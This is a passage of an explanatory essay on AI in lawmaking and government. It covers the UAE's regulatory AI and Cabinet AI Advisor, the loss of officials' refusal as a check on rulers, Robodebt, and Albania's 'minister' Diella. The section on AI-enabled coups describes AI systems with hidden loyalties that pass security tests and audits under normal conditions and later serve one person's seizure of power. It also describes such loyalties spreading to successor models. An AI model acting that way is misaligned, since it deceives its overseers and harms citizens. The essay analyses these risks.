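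Public comments are supposed to catch problems earlier, but Calo points out that people can now use AI to file them. An agency that receives 100,000 machine-written comments will want a machine to sort them, as Consult does in Britain. One program could then draft the rule, others could write the objections, and another could summarise those objections for the official who signs. Each use saves somebody time, and the agency would still have followed every step of the procedure, even if people had written almost none of the comments themselves.

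Governments would also depend on the companies that supply the models. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School, warns that if governments put AI at the centre of the process, an outage, a sudden change to a model or pressure from a vendor could alter decisions. A department whose lawyers no longer write first drafts would also find it hard to refuse the vendor's next contract.

### How far up the ladder these uses go

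The reported cases stand on the first three rungs of the ladder of delegation, which are sorting, advice and drafting.

| Use of AI | Who uses it | Who decides | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | British government departments | Ministers, then Parliament where an Act is needed | Sorting |
| Amendment grouping in the Italian Senate | Parliamentary staff | Senators | Sorting |
| Ulysses | Staff of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies | Deputies | Sorting, moving into advice |
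| New Zealand's explanatory notes | The office that drafts the laws | Members of parliament | Drafting, but only of notes (trial) |
| Chatbots in the US House and the European Parliament | Members and their staff | The chamber | Drafting |
| Porto Alegre's ordinance | One councillor | The council, which did not know | Drafting |
| Vulcan in Virginia | State agencies, on the governor's order | Agency officials | Advice, with the capacity to draft |
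| Gemini for transport rules | A federal department | Agency officials | Drafting (planned) |

How much of the work AI does is, by itself, a poor guide to the danger. A chatbot wrote all of Porto Alegre's ordinance, but an elected council had to pass it and could repeal it the next week. Consult only sorts letters, but it does so for ministers who write the bill, so a theme it misses may never reach Parliament.

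Virginia comes closest to the fourth rung, where AI ranks the options and a human approves the result. The governor set the aim and the software looks for rules to cut, but the state has not reached that rung because officials still choose which cuts to propose. A governor could take it there with just one more executive order, telling agencies to propose every cut on the software's list unless they could justify keeping the rule.

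## AI law-drafting inside the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates

Since April 2025, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has been planning an AI system that would find gaps in the country's laws and draft text to fill them. Unlike a governor of Virginia, the cabinet doesn't have to work with an elected legislature or leave office after four years. This is the closest known arrangement to the feared combination of AI lawmaking and authoritarian rule. The concentration of power largely predates the AI, because a few hereditary rulers already had the last word on federal law. The AI is much less advanced, and the drafting system was still in development in late November 2026.

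### Who makes federal law

The constitution, published in English as Constitute's *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*, unites seven emirates in a federation. The emirates' hereditary rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest legislative and executive body. The cabinet prepares bills. Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum heads the cabinet and is also vice president and ruler of Dubai, so he can help write a law in the cabinet and then help ratify it in the Supreme Council.

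The nearest equivalent to a parliament is the Federal National Council (FNC). It has 40 seats: eight each for Abu Dhabi and Dubai, six each for Sharjah and Ras Al Khaimah, and four each for the three smallest emirates (Federal National Council, 2016). The rulers appoint half of the members. The authorities select about a third of citizens for an electoral college, which chooses the other half.

A bill goes from the cabinet to the FNC, then to the president, who presents it to the Supreme Council. Article 89 of the constitution lets the FNC pass, amend or reject bills, including financial ones, according to *Powers of the National Assembly* (2015), which quotes a translation that uses a different name for the FNC. But under Article 110, if the FNC rejects a bill, or makes changes that the president or the Supreme Council dislikes, they can send it back. If the FNC refuses again, the president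 can still issue the law once the Supreme Council has ratified it.

The FNC can therefore delay a law and argue against it, and ministers may sometimes give way, but it cannot block a law the rulers want. A refusal like the Turkish parliament's in 2003 would only have delayed the bill.

It has even less say over decree-laws and cabinet resolutions. When a law is urgent and the Supreme Council is not in session, the president and the cabinet can issue it as a decree-law, which the rulers then confirm or cancel. The country's main personal data law, from 2021, is a decree-law. The cabinet also makes binding rules by resolution, as it did in September 2026 for testing and licensing driverless vehicles.

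### The office and its 70% target

On 14 April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its General Secretariat, the staff that supports its work. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* reports that the office would lead work on an AI system covering federal and local legislation that would speed up law-making by "up to 70 percent". The system would save time in research, drafting, evaluation and enactment.

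The announcement gave no baseline, and "up to" makes the 70% figure hard to test. Suppose a law takes ten months, three of which go on research and drafting. If software did all that work in an afternoon, the law would still take seven months, a saving of 30%. To save 70%, the government would have to cut another four months from the time people spend commenting, bargaining and agreeing. That may be possible for an undisputed technical rule, but for a disputed law it would mean less time for objections.

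Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) argues that drafting rarely holds up a law, even when only a small group of royal elites has to agree. The UAE's data law supports this. It took effect in January 2022 but needed further regulations on matters such as when companies must report a leak. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) noted in June 2026 that the government had still not issued them, and drafting is unlikely to explain a delay of more than four years.

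### How the system is supposed to work

The government presented its design in a white paper at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to the state news agency WAM (2026), the General Secretariat developed the paper with the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) and Presight, a company in the technology group G42. PwC's *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* describes it as a road map. Both companies sell services of this kind, so they are not neutral judges of whether the design is useful.

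The design centres on a "unified regulatory digital twin". Engineers use the term for a computer model of a real object, such as a jet engine, that they update with data from the original. This one would model a country's legal system rather than voters, as Hidalgo's digital twins would. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* explains that the twin would combine legislation, regulation and case law from across the country, including the financial free zones, which have their own rules. The General Secretariat also wants to connect it to government procedures and services.

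Suppose a hot country bans outdoor building work at midday in summer, but the ban doesn't mention delivery riders. The twin would store the ban in a form that software can read and link it to court rulings and to records from the services that enforce it. An official could then ask which laws protect riders from the heat and how a proposed rule would interact with them.

The system would also search the law for gaps, conflicts and redundancies without being asked, and monitor new laws abroad. For example, it might detect that delivery riders keep collapsing at midday and that another country's ban on midday work covers them. It would then draft an amendment, within parameters set by people, for legal specialists to review.

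The system would simulate the amendment's effects before anybody issued it, and might forecast 300 fewer cases of heatstroke a year and slower deliveries at lunchtime. If the government adopted the change, software would monitor the results against defined metrics, and policymakers could respond with guidance or what the white paper calls "local adjustments". UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) adds that direct links to government databases would enforce rules immediately and make compliance automatic. In the example, the licensing system might block a delivery company as soon as its riders' phones moved at midday.

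This resembles Tagiew's procedure, except that the UAE says people will decide. Under the white paper's rule, "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", AI assists legislators without replacing them, and humans make the decisions at every critical point. Marie Chowdhry of Pinsent Masons thinks this suggests audit trails, risk reviews, kill switches and powers tied to particular roles. These would be useful, but she is inferring what the government has in mind, and a kill switch's independence depends on that of the official who controls it.

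Much depends on which points count as critical. Issuing a new law presumably does. Choosing the metrics has the same effect as setting objective weights, although it may look like technical work. If the metrics covered delivery times and company costs but left out heatstroke, the system would report that protecting the riders had failed. Many riders in the Gulf are foreign workers, who cannot vote even for the FNC. Similarly, if officials stopped treating small "local adjustments" as critical, software could change the rules a little at a time without anyone having decided on the overall result. The government has announced no exception for such adjustments, and the General Secretariat says human legislators will approve and issue regulations.

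Searching for gaps also involves political judgment. Legislators sometimes leave a group out of a law deliberately, perhaps because companies objected and the rest would not have passed otherwise. A program that has only the text and the data could report that compromise as an oversight. In the democratic examples, people mostly decided what a law should be about before a chatbot helped to write it. The Emirati system would also help to choose the subject, so it would influence laws before there was a draft for anyone to review.

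### "Firmly human" authority

Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said in Davos that "AI may inform decision-making, but responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human," according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). She also promised legality, privacy, due process and full human oversight.

Outside experts had raised concerns nine months earlier in the Financial Times' *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025). Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School saw an underlying ambition to turn AI into "some sort of co-legislator". Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford, said that models still made things up and were unreliable: "We can't trust them." Marina De Vos, a computer scientist at Bath, worried that an AI might propose something that made sense to a machine but not in a human society.

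Models have improved a great deal since April 2025, so Straub's verdict may be too harsh for those the UAE eventually uses. De Vos's worry is harder to dismiss, because a more capable system might pursue a badly chosen metric more effectively. The assurance partly answers these experts, since human decision-makers could catch a strange proposal, within the limits of human review already described.

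Keeping humans in control of AI law-drafting does not reassure people who fear the ruler more than the AI, because the ruler would be the human in control. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that the autocratic UAE had found sweeping digitalisation easier than many democracies had, because its leaders could move fast and experiment. They can move fast partly because few people can stop them. Schneier on Security argues that the plan would simply give hereditary rulers new tools to "express, enact, and enforce their preferred policies".

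In November 2026, Al Hammadi gave the example of a trade licence that an AI agent processes and issues. She said the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and challenge a wrong or biased decision, as Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports. That could help a shopkeeper whose application the software mishandled, but it would do little for one who thought the licensing law itself was unfair, since an appeal normally checks whether officials applied the law correctly.

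### The advisers in the cabinet room

Another AI system is already closer to the UAE's rulers than the legislative system, which gets most of the attention abroad. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. On 2 September 2026 the cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, which matches much of that description. Its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects and make recommendations to ministers. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) reports both the launch and the "start of use".

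The assistants assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item and compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026), the system also connects new topics to past cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on each. Formally, this is advice, the second rung of the ladder of delegation. But a minister with 40 items on the agenda and a recommendation for each could drift to the fourth rung, where the machine chooses and a person approves.

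WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026) reports that the recommendations draw on an "approved set of inputs and sources". Whoever approves the sources can therefore shape the recommendations without changing the software. If the set left out critical reports on migrant labour, for example, 32 assistants could agree that a labour law had no serious faults. The article also reports that the system keeps cabinet business confidential. Most cabinets do the same, often for good reasons, but in a democracy an opposition can question ministers about the resulting bill.

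At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from AI agents and the Cabinet AI Advisor, to keep work going and speed up decisions. This may only mean that ministers receive and approve papers between meetings, or it could mean that software handles much of the process from proposal to published decision. The announcement mentions a "governed framework" without describing it. Because cabinet resolutions don't need the FNC's approval, this system could affect binding rules sooner than the digital twin does.

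Bills also pass through a smaller body of ministers on their way to the cabinet. In April 2026 the prime minister renamed this body the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council* says the council reviews proposed legislation and supervises projects that expand the government's use of AI. At a meeting in September, the council discussed the strategy for AI agents and then draft rules on genomics, company law, telemarketing and tax, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). Its chairman, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, said AI agents should help "shape policies and decisions".

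In June 2026 the government also created a federal authority for AI and data by merging three existing bodies. It sets standards for the government's use of AI, makes sure federal bodies comply and can propose legislation. It might well catch a ministry using a faulty system, but it is poorly placed to challenge the cabinet's own adviser because a minister of state chairs it and it reports to the cabinet. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* notes that the UAE has no general AI law comparable to the European Union's, which gives outsiders fewer legal standards to hold the authority to.

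### From announcement to use

Most recently, on 25 November 2026, the cabinet approved a strategy for AI agents and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run such agents. Two days later, 17 companies joined as suppliers, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). The government wants AI agents to support half of its sectors, services and processes within two years, a target it first set in April 2026.

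Some of the strategy's other targets are hard to interpret. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists a 90% improvement in the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs. If 80 of every 100 documents are already correct, accuracy cannot rise by 90%. The target might mean cutting the 20 faulty documents to two, but nobody could check that without a count of current errors.

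Emirati newspapers describe the technology with Arabic terms that differ in meaning. Emarat Al Youm's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة* gives the English word "agentic" next to an Arabic phrase that means "assistive AI", while Al Bayan uses a phrase that means "self-executing". A ministry could plausibly follow the same policy with either a tool that waits for instructions or one that acts by itself.

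| Project | Announced | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system for legislation, under the Regulatory Intelligence Office | April 2025 | In development, release sought in 2027 |
| White paper with Presight and PwC | January 2026 | Published as a design |
| AI agents for tax audits, procurement, customer service and IT support | May 2026 | Launched |
| Federal authority for AI and data | June 2026 | Established |
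| Cabinet AI Advisor | September 2026 | Reported to be in use |
| AI-supported system for issuing cabinet decisions | September 2026 | Approved, extent of use unclear |
| FedAI | November 2026 | Approved, with its first suppliers |

The four agents launched in May do administrative work, and none of them writes law. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes one that helps auditors verify data and another that finds information for staff who answer the public. The digital twin remains a plan, and in November 2026 Al Hammadi still presented the 70% as an aim.

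No independent evaluation of the legislative system or the Cabinet AI Advisor appears to be public. The favourable accounts come from the government, its partners and people close to it. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), members of a government training programme praise the Advisor and say it will not replace ministers, though one of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, also calls for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. A useful evaluation would compare the Advisor's forecasts with what happened and count how often ministers rejected its recommendations. The evaluators would also need the power to publish embarrassing results.

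### What AI adds to a dominant executive

The Emirati executive could already change the law quickly without AI. Al Hammadi said in Davos that the government had updated 90% of federal legislation while it was still developing the AI system, and she called this the largest legislative reform in the country's history. One reader of the essay on Schneier's blog argued that an absolute monarch doesn't need new tools because the law hardly restricts him anyway. The UAE isn't exactly an absolute monarchy, since power is divided among seven rulers, but the objection is a good one because the FNC cannot block a law for long.

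A ruler with unlimited legal power still has limited staff and time. Schneier on Security predicts that AI will affect how detailed laws are more than how quickly they are written, because it could write separate provisions for thousands of special cases. If a cabinet wanted to charge for business licences, a team of lawyers might write ten fee categories, while an AI could write 2,000, divided by trade, size and district. One category might fit only a company owned by a minister's cousin. The political scientist Amy McKay calls such hidden loopholes "microlegislation".

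Another reader objected that so much detail is pointless if the AI faithfully applies a general principle, since the law could just state the principle. This is a fair criticism of an honest fee schedule, but it doesn't apply to a favour for the cousin, because the government would not want to state the principle behind it. A third reader suggested that the opposition could use AI to find the loopholes. This would help more in a chamber where the opposition had enough votes to close them.

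AI could also help the executive learn more about the country. Autocrats often struggle to learn what people think, because criticism is risky and officials prefer to pass on good news. The planned system would connect laws with court judgments, public services and public opinion. This could benefit residents. If thousands of people fail to complete the same form, the cabinet could find out and change the rule without waiting for someone to risk complaining. According to Schneier on Security, platforms where the public could comment on legislation hold the most promise. But the cabinet would decide what to do with the comments, and people who were ignored would have no representative able to delay the law.

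The system might shift power among the emirates' rulers. Each emirate makes local laws, and an office in the federal cabinet would hold a live map of them all that marks the conflicts. Removing conflicts would help companies that work across the country. It could also put pressure on a small emirate to give up a local rule that its ruler likes, especially if the software treated the federal version as the correct one. The Supreme Council would still have to ratify federal laws, so the rulers could resist if they noticed what was happening.

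The government would come to depend on its suppliers too. FedAI's first 17 suppliers include Presight and other companies in the G42 group, but also Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Oracle and IBM. The strategy's target is to run at least 90% of the government's AI agents and models on secure government infrastructure, which would make it harder for a foreign company to cut off the service or read the data. The models would still carry assumptions from their developers' training, and a cabinet that consulted a model on every bill could absorb them without noticing.

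The Emirati design may matter most outside the UAE, in countries whose parliaments have much more power to lose than the FNC does. WAM presents the design as an invitation to partners worldwide, and PwC calls the white paper a reference point for governments globally. A prime minister in such a country could adopt the same system and, as in the UAE, put it in the cabinet's secretariat. The executive would then have the map of the law, the list of gaps, the forecasts and the first drafts, while members of parliament would have to ask for access.

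## How replacing officials with AI removes a limit on rulers

A prime minister who copied the Emirati system would get new laws quickly, but he would still need people to carry them out. Suppose one of those laws closes the opposition newspapers. Nothing happens until a clerk cancels their licences, a bank official freezes their accounts, police officers lock the doors and a judge turns down the appeal. Any of these people can refuse, ask for the order in writing, lose the file for a month or send a copy to a journalist. If software did their jobs, the prime minister could enforce the law without their cooperation.

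### When officials refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and prepared to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, where their opponents had gathered. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed after three days. Two years earlier in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The authorities removed him from command and later imprisoned him. Other officers led his soldiers in, and the army killed at least several hundred people.

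Refusal is a stronger check when a ruler can't easily find someone else to do the job. The plotters in Moscow had few other units they could rely on, whereas China's leaders could replace a general within days. But one clerk who leaks the order can warn the whole country even if all her colleagues obey.

Software might also refuse unlawful orders if its makers trained it to, but a ruler who wanted to give such orders would prefer software without that training.

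### Twenty officials or one model

The more officials who can stop a ruler's order, the less likely it is to be carried out. Suppose an order has to pass through 20 officials, any of whom can stop it, and each refuses independently with probability 0.1. The order gets past the first official with probability 0.9, past the first two with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and past all 20 with probability 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%.

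Now suppose one AI model fills all 20 posts and is just as likely to refuse. If every copy judges the order the same way, the 20 posts amount to one decision, and the order goes through 90% of the time. The average number of refusals per order is still two. But independent officials' refusals are spread out, so most orders meet at least one, while the copies all refuse one order in ten and all carry out the other nine.

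Copies of a model can disagree when they receive different information. The copy that cancels a newspaper's licence might detect a political motive that the copy freezing a bank account does not. This would bring the figure below 90%. But splitting the order into harmless-looking pieces could help the ruler, since each copy might then have no grounds to refuse.

A ruler whose order an AI refused could reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 90% chance of success, he would succeed within two attempts 99% of the time. He could also test different wordings on a private copy of the model before giving the order. A human official who had refused once would probably remember the order and might warn her colleagues about it.

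### Fear, rank and replacement

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the officials decide independently. They work for the same ruler, read the same newspapers and see what happens to anyone who refuses. A junior clerk may comply because her manager has already signed, and the manager may have signed because he expected the lawyers to object.

Suppose the ruler is weak half the time, and each of 20 officials then refuses an order with probability 0.19. The other half of the time they all fear him, and each refuses with probability 0.01. The average probability of refusal is still 0.1. An order gets through only if no official refuses, which happens about 1.5% of the time when he is weak and 82% of the time when they fear him, or 42% overall. If every official copies the first one, 20 people provide no more protection than one model.

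The calculation also assumes that a refusal is final. If the ruler can replace each refuser once, with somebody equally likely to refuse, the ruler fails at a given post only if both people refuse. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so the ruler succeeds at all 20 posts 82% of the time.

| Who handles the order | Chance that it goes through |
|---|---|
| 20 independent officials | 12% |
| 20 officials who are all afraid half the time | 42% |
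| 20 independent officials, with one replacement for each refuser | 82% |
| 20 officials who all copy the first | 90% |
| One model in all 20 posts, judging the order once | 90% |

Replacing people takes time and attracts attention, though. In October 1973, US President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned. His deputy also refused and left office. The next in line dismissed Cox that same evening, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned less than ten months later. If software had carried out the order, there would have been no resignations to draw the public's attention.

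Officials can also resist more effectively when they act together. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, senior civil servants refused to work for the new government and the unions called a general strike. The putsch failed within a week. Most of those civil servants would probably have given in if they had been acting alone.

The protection a country would lose by automating its administration therefore depends on how its officials behave now. If they already obey out of fear, the loss might be small, much as the UAE's rulers gain little extra legal power from AI. But even a dictator whose officials obey him must keep them afraid or well paid, and he can never be sure how they would behave in a crisis. Obedient software would remove that expense and much of that uncertainty.

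### Replacing people in order to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how someone could deliberately use this to seize power. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed many people to support them, or at least to stand aside. The report argues that with AI that surpasses people in the skills that matter for taking power, a very small group or even one person could do it, including in an established democracy.

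A head of government could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. He could cite lower costs or an emergency as the reason, and the systems might do the ordinary work very well. Nobody would have to hide the instruction to obey him, because it sounds much like the duty officials already have. The difference would appear only when he gave an order that officials would have refused, and the systems carried it out.

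The paper also warns that the leaders of an AI company could build systems with hidden loyalties, which seem to obey the law but serve those leaders. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and then join a coup once the army had deployed them. Similarly, a system in an automated legislature might rank thousands of water and housing laws fairly but, once a state of emergency was in force, favour any draft that extended one person's term of office. An auditor who tested it only under normal conditions would find nothing wrong. If AI systems also help to build their successors, a hidden loyalty could spread to later models without anybody adding it again.

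The paper also warns that a few people inside a government or an AI company could be the only ones able to use the most capable systems, and could have them plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers or write propaganda. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would once have had to consult lawyers, pollsters and generals, any of whom might have told others. He could instead ask an AI system in private, while the courts and the opposition might have only the weaker version that everyone else used.

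No one is known to have staged a coup by replacing officials with AI, so the argument rests on what past coups required and on how AI is likely to develop. It is strongest if machines also replace the people who use force. A president with 10,000 loyal AI clerks can stop pensions and cancel passports, but if he loses an election and refuses to leave, the outcome may still depend on human soldiers. This is why the automation of the armed forces matters so much to the argument.

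### Needing citizens less

A state could also lose this check without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. It suggests that this dependence may matter even more than elections, which are a more visible source of pressure. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers and police to keep it in power, and people to write, interpret and enforce its laws. Even a totalitarian state has to find people to staff its security services.

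These needs have pushed governments to give people something in return. A state that wants a skilled workforce has to pay for schools, and one that wants a motivated army may have to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments' investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later.

They compare the future they fear to a "rentier state", which gets its income from sources such as oil instead of taxing its people. The United Arab Emirates, which levies no personal income tax, is a standard example. Rulers of such states have less reason to bargain with taxpayers, and they can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. If AI did most of a country's work, profits from AI might play the same role as oil revenue.

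Suppose taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's revenue. A policy that drives a tenth of the taxed wages out of the country costs the government 6% of its revenue, which gives it a reason to reconsider. If AI companies later supply most of the revenue and wages only 10%, the same policy costs the government 1%, so it has less reason to reconsider.

On this account, the security services limit a government in two ways. A government cannot do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits police and soldiers, and individual officers can refuse an order. Automating these services would weaken both limits. It would also help the state watch its people and break up protests before they grew, so citizens could lose revolt as a last resort.

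This limit on rulers could disappear without anyone intending it. A finance minister might replace tax clerks because software is cheaper. Her successor might automate police dispatch because the neighbouring country's emergency services have become faster, and a third minister might have AI draft regulations because the rules have become too complicated for his lawyers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the results could be very good at first, with less crime, less low-level corruption and better public services. Voters might approve of each step and would keep their votes, but politicians would come to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing law is.

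The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil arrived. Pensioners are an even better counterexample, because they pay less tax than workers in most countries and seldom serve in the army, yet politicians court them for their votes. This suggests that elections can protect people whom the state doesn't otherwise need. But pensioners have working relatives who would object if the government stopped pensioners from voting. Nobody knows whether elections would still protect citizens if the state needed hardly any of them.

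The two accounts call for different precautions. Building a secretly loyal system is wrong, and an inspector might find evidence of it. In the gradual case, every system may do what its lawful owner asked, so testing the systems one by one would miss the problem. The accounts also differ on who benefits. A coup puts a particular person or group in charge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think even politicians might eventually lose control.

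Gradual automation could still make a coup easier. If ministers had already replaced the licensing clerks, the bank inspectors and half the police with AI to save money, a later prime minister who wanted to seize power would face few officials who could refuse his orders, even though he had removed none of them himself.

### Robodebt

Australia provides a test of how much officials protect people when a government automates unlawful decisions. In 2015 it began a programme, later known as Robodebt, to recover money it believed it had overpaid to people on benefits. The programme used record matching and some arithmetic, not AI.

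People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The system took a person's income from tax records, which usually covered a longer period, and averaged it across the fortnights. If the average was higher than what the person had reported, the system treated the difference as undeclared income. The person then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

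Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her earnings of A$26,000, averaged over all 26 fortnights, come to A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no earnings during her 13 fortnights on benefits, but the system would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of them.

The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, which an annual average doesn't show. The average therefore could not prove that anyone owed a debt, and the government had no legal right to make people disprove debts it had not established.

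In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

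Many officials knew about the problem early on. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014, before the programme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that reached the cabinet in 2015 left out the need for new legislation. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who handled the cases, told her superiors that the system was raising false debts and wrote to the head of her department. Other staff talked to journalists. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the programme, and because such rulings were not normally published, other people with similar debts did not learn of them. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded that the method was unlawful, and the department left the firm's advice in draft.

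Outsiders stopped the programme. Victoria Legal Aid, which provides free legal help, took two cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The government cancelled the first woman's debt before the court could rule. During the second case, the government's chief legal adviser told it that the method was unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone, and a few days later it conceded the case. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

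Officials were present throughout Robodebt's four years, but most of those who objected could not limit the government in the way the 20 officials in the calculation could. Taylor could complain, but the computer sent the letters whether she agreed or not. Before automation, staff checked discrepancies by hand, often by contacting employers, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. At its height, the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week. By automating the checks, the government removed the step at which a person might have noticed that the woman in the example had done nothing wrong.

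The conduct of the senior officials is harder to dismiss, because they had the power to stop the programme and had received legal warnings, yet they let it continue. Their behaviour is closer to the case in which everyone copies the first person. It suggests that a few people at the top of an automated system protect the public less than many people lower down who handle individual cases and can refuse to go on.

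Australians learned who had ignored the warnings because the royal commission could read human officials' emails and question them under oath. The courts were also independent enough to be a real threat to the government. A ruler who had automated both the officials' work and the courts would not have faced either problem.

### Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI "minister" for public procurement (the state's buying of goods and services). Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, according to the Greek news site Reporter. The government gave no details about human oversight or how it would prevent people from manipulating the system.

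Diella had begun earlier that year as a chatbot on the e-Albania website, where it helped people get official documents. The National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*. The government gave Diella the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha and had the avatar address parliament.

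Rama had a reasonable argument for it. Procurement has long been a source of corruption scandals in Albania, and the European Union expects the country to deal with corruption before it joins. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) repeats his January 2026 remark to the New York Times that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and is not afraid of reprisals. He called Albania "a country of cousins", where completely fair dealings are hard to achieve.

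An AI official has no relatives to favour, which is useful to an honest government but would also suit a dishonest one. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want AI because, if they can control it, it won't take bribes, build its own power base or defy its superiors on grounds of conscience. A government that replaces officials with such a system to end bribery also removes people who might refuse its orders on moral grounds.

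Diella's legal status is much more modest than its title suggests. Two presidential decrees that appointed Prime Minister Rama and his cabinet in September 2025 also made him responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those provisions, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry without a constitutional basis. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

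According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet. Diella is an AI platform without legal personality and cannot act independently. The court described Diella's task as helping to process data faster and more efficiently, especially in public tenders. It also held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Whoever holds the power by law stays responsible for anything done through the software.

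The judges also rejected the idea that Diella might count as a ministry. They noted that it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it.

Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists conditions the court set for any use of AI in government, including a clear legal basis, human oversight, protection against discrimination, and a way to suspend the system if somebody might have tampered with its data. These conditions could become important if the government gives Diella more to do.

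However, the court did not decide whether a government may call software a minister. It held that the decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and so were not the kind of general rules it could review at the request of these members. It also held that the members could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not shown that anyone had infringed their own powers. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a human being who takes political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image. According to Radio Nacional, another judge agreed with the outcome but warned that such broad reasoning might make it harder for people to bring cases later.

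Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella* (2026) reports that Diella's appointment and operation remained in force after the ruling. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that Rama was still promoting it in September 2026, telling the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. So in late 2026 Albania had a "minister" that was legally a data-processing tool under the prime minister's responsibility. It is unclear how many tenders, if any, the software has decided.

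Bisha's lawsuit gives a fair idea of who controls Diella. The defendants are the cabinet, the prime minister, the National Agency for Information Society and a private company that worked on the project, according to the Greek news site Newsit. Bisha says she agreed to lend her face and voice only to the e-Albania assistant, and she is asking for €1 million. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella at once but let the case go ahead, according to Ta Nea.

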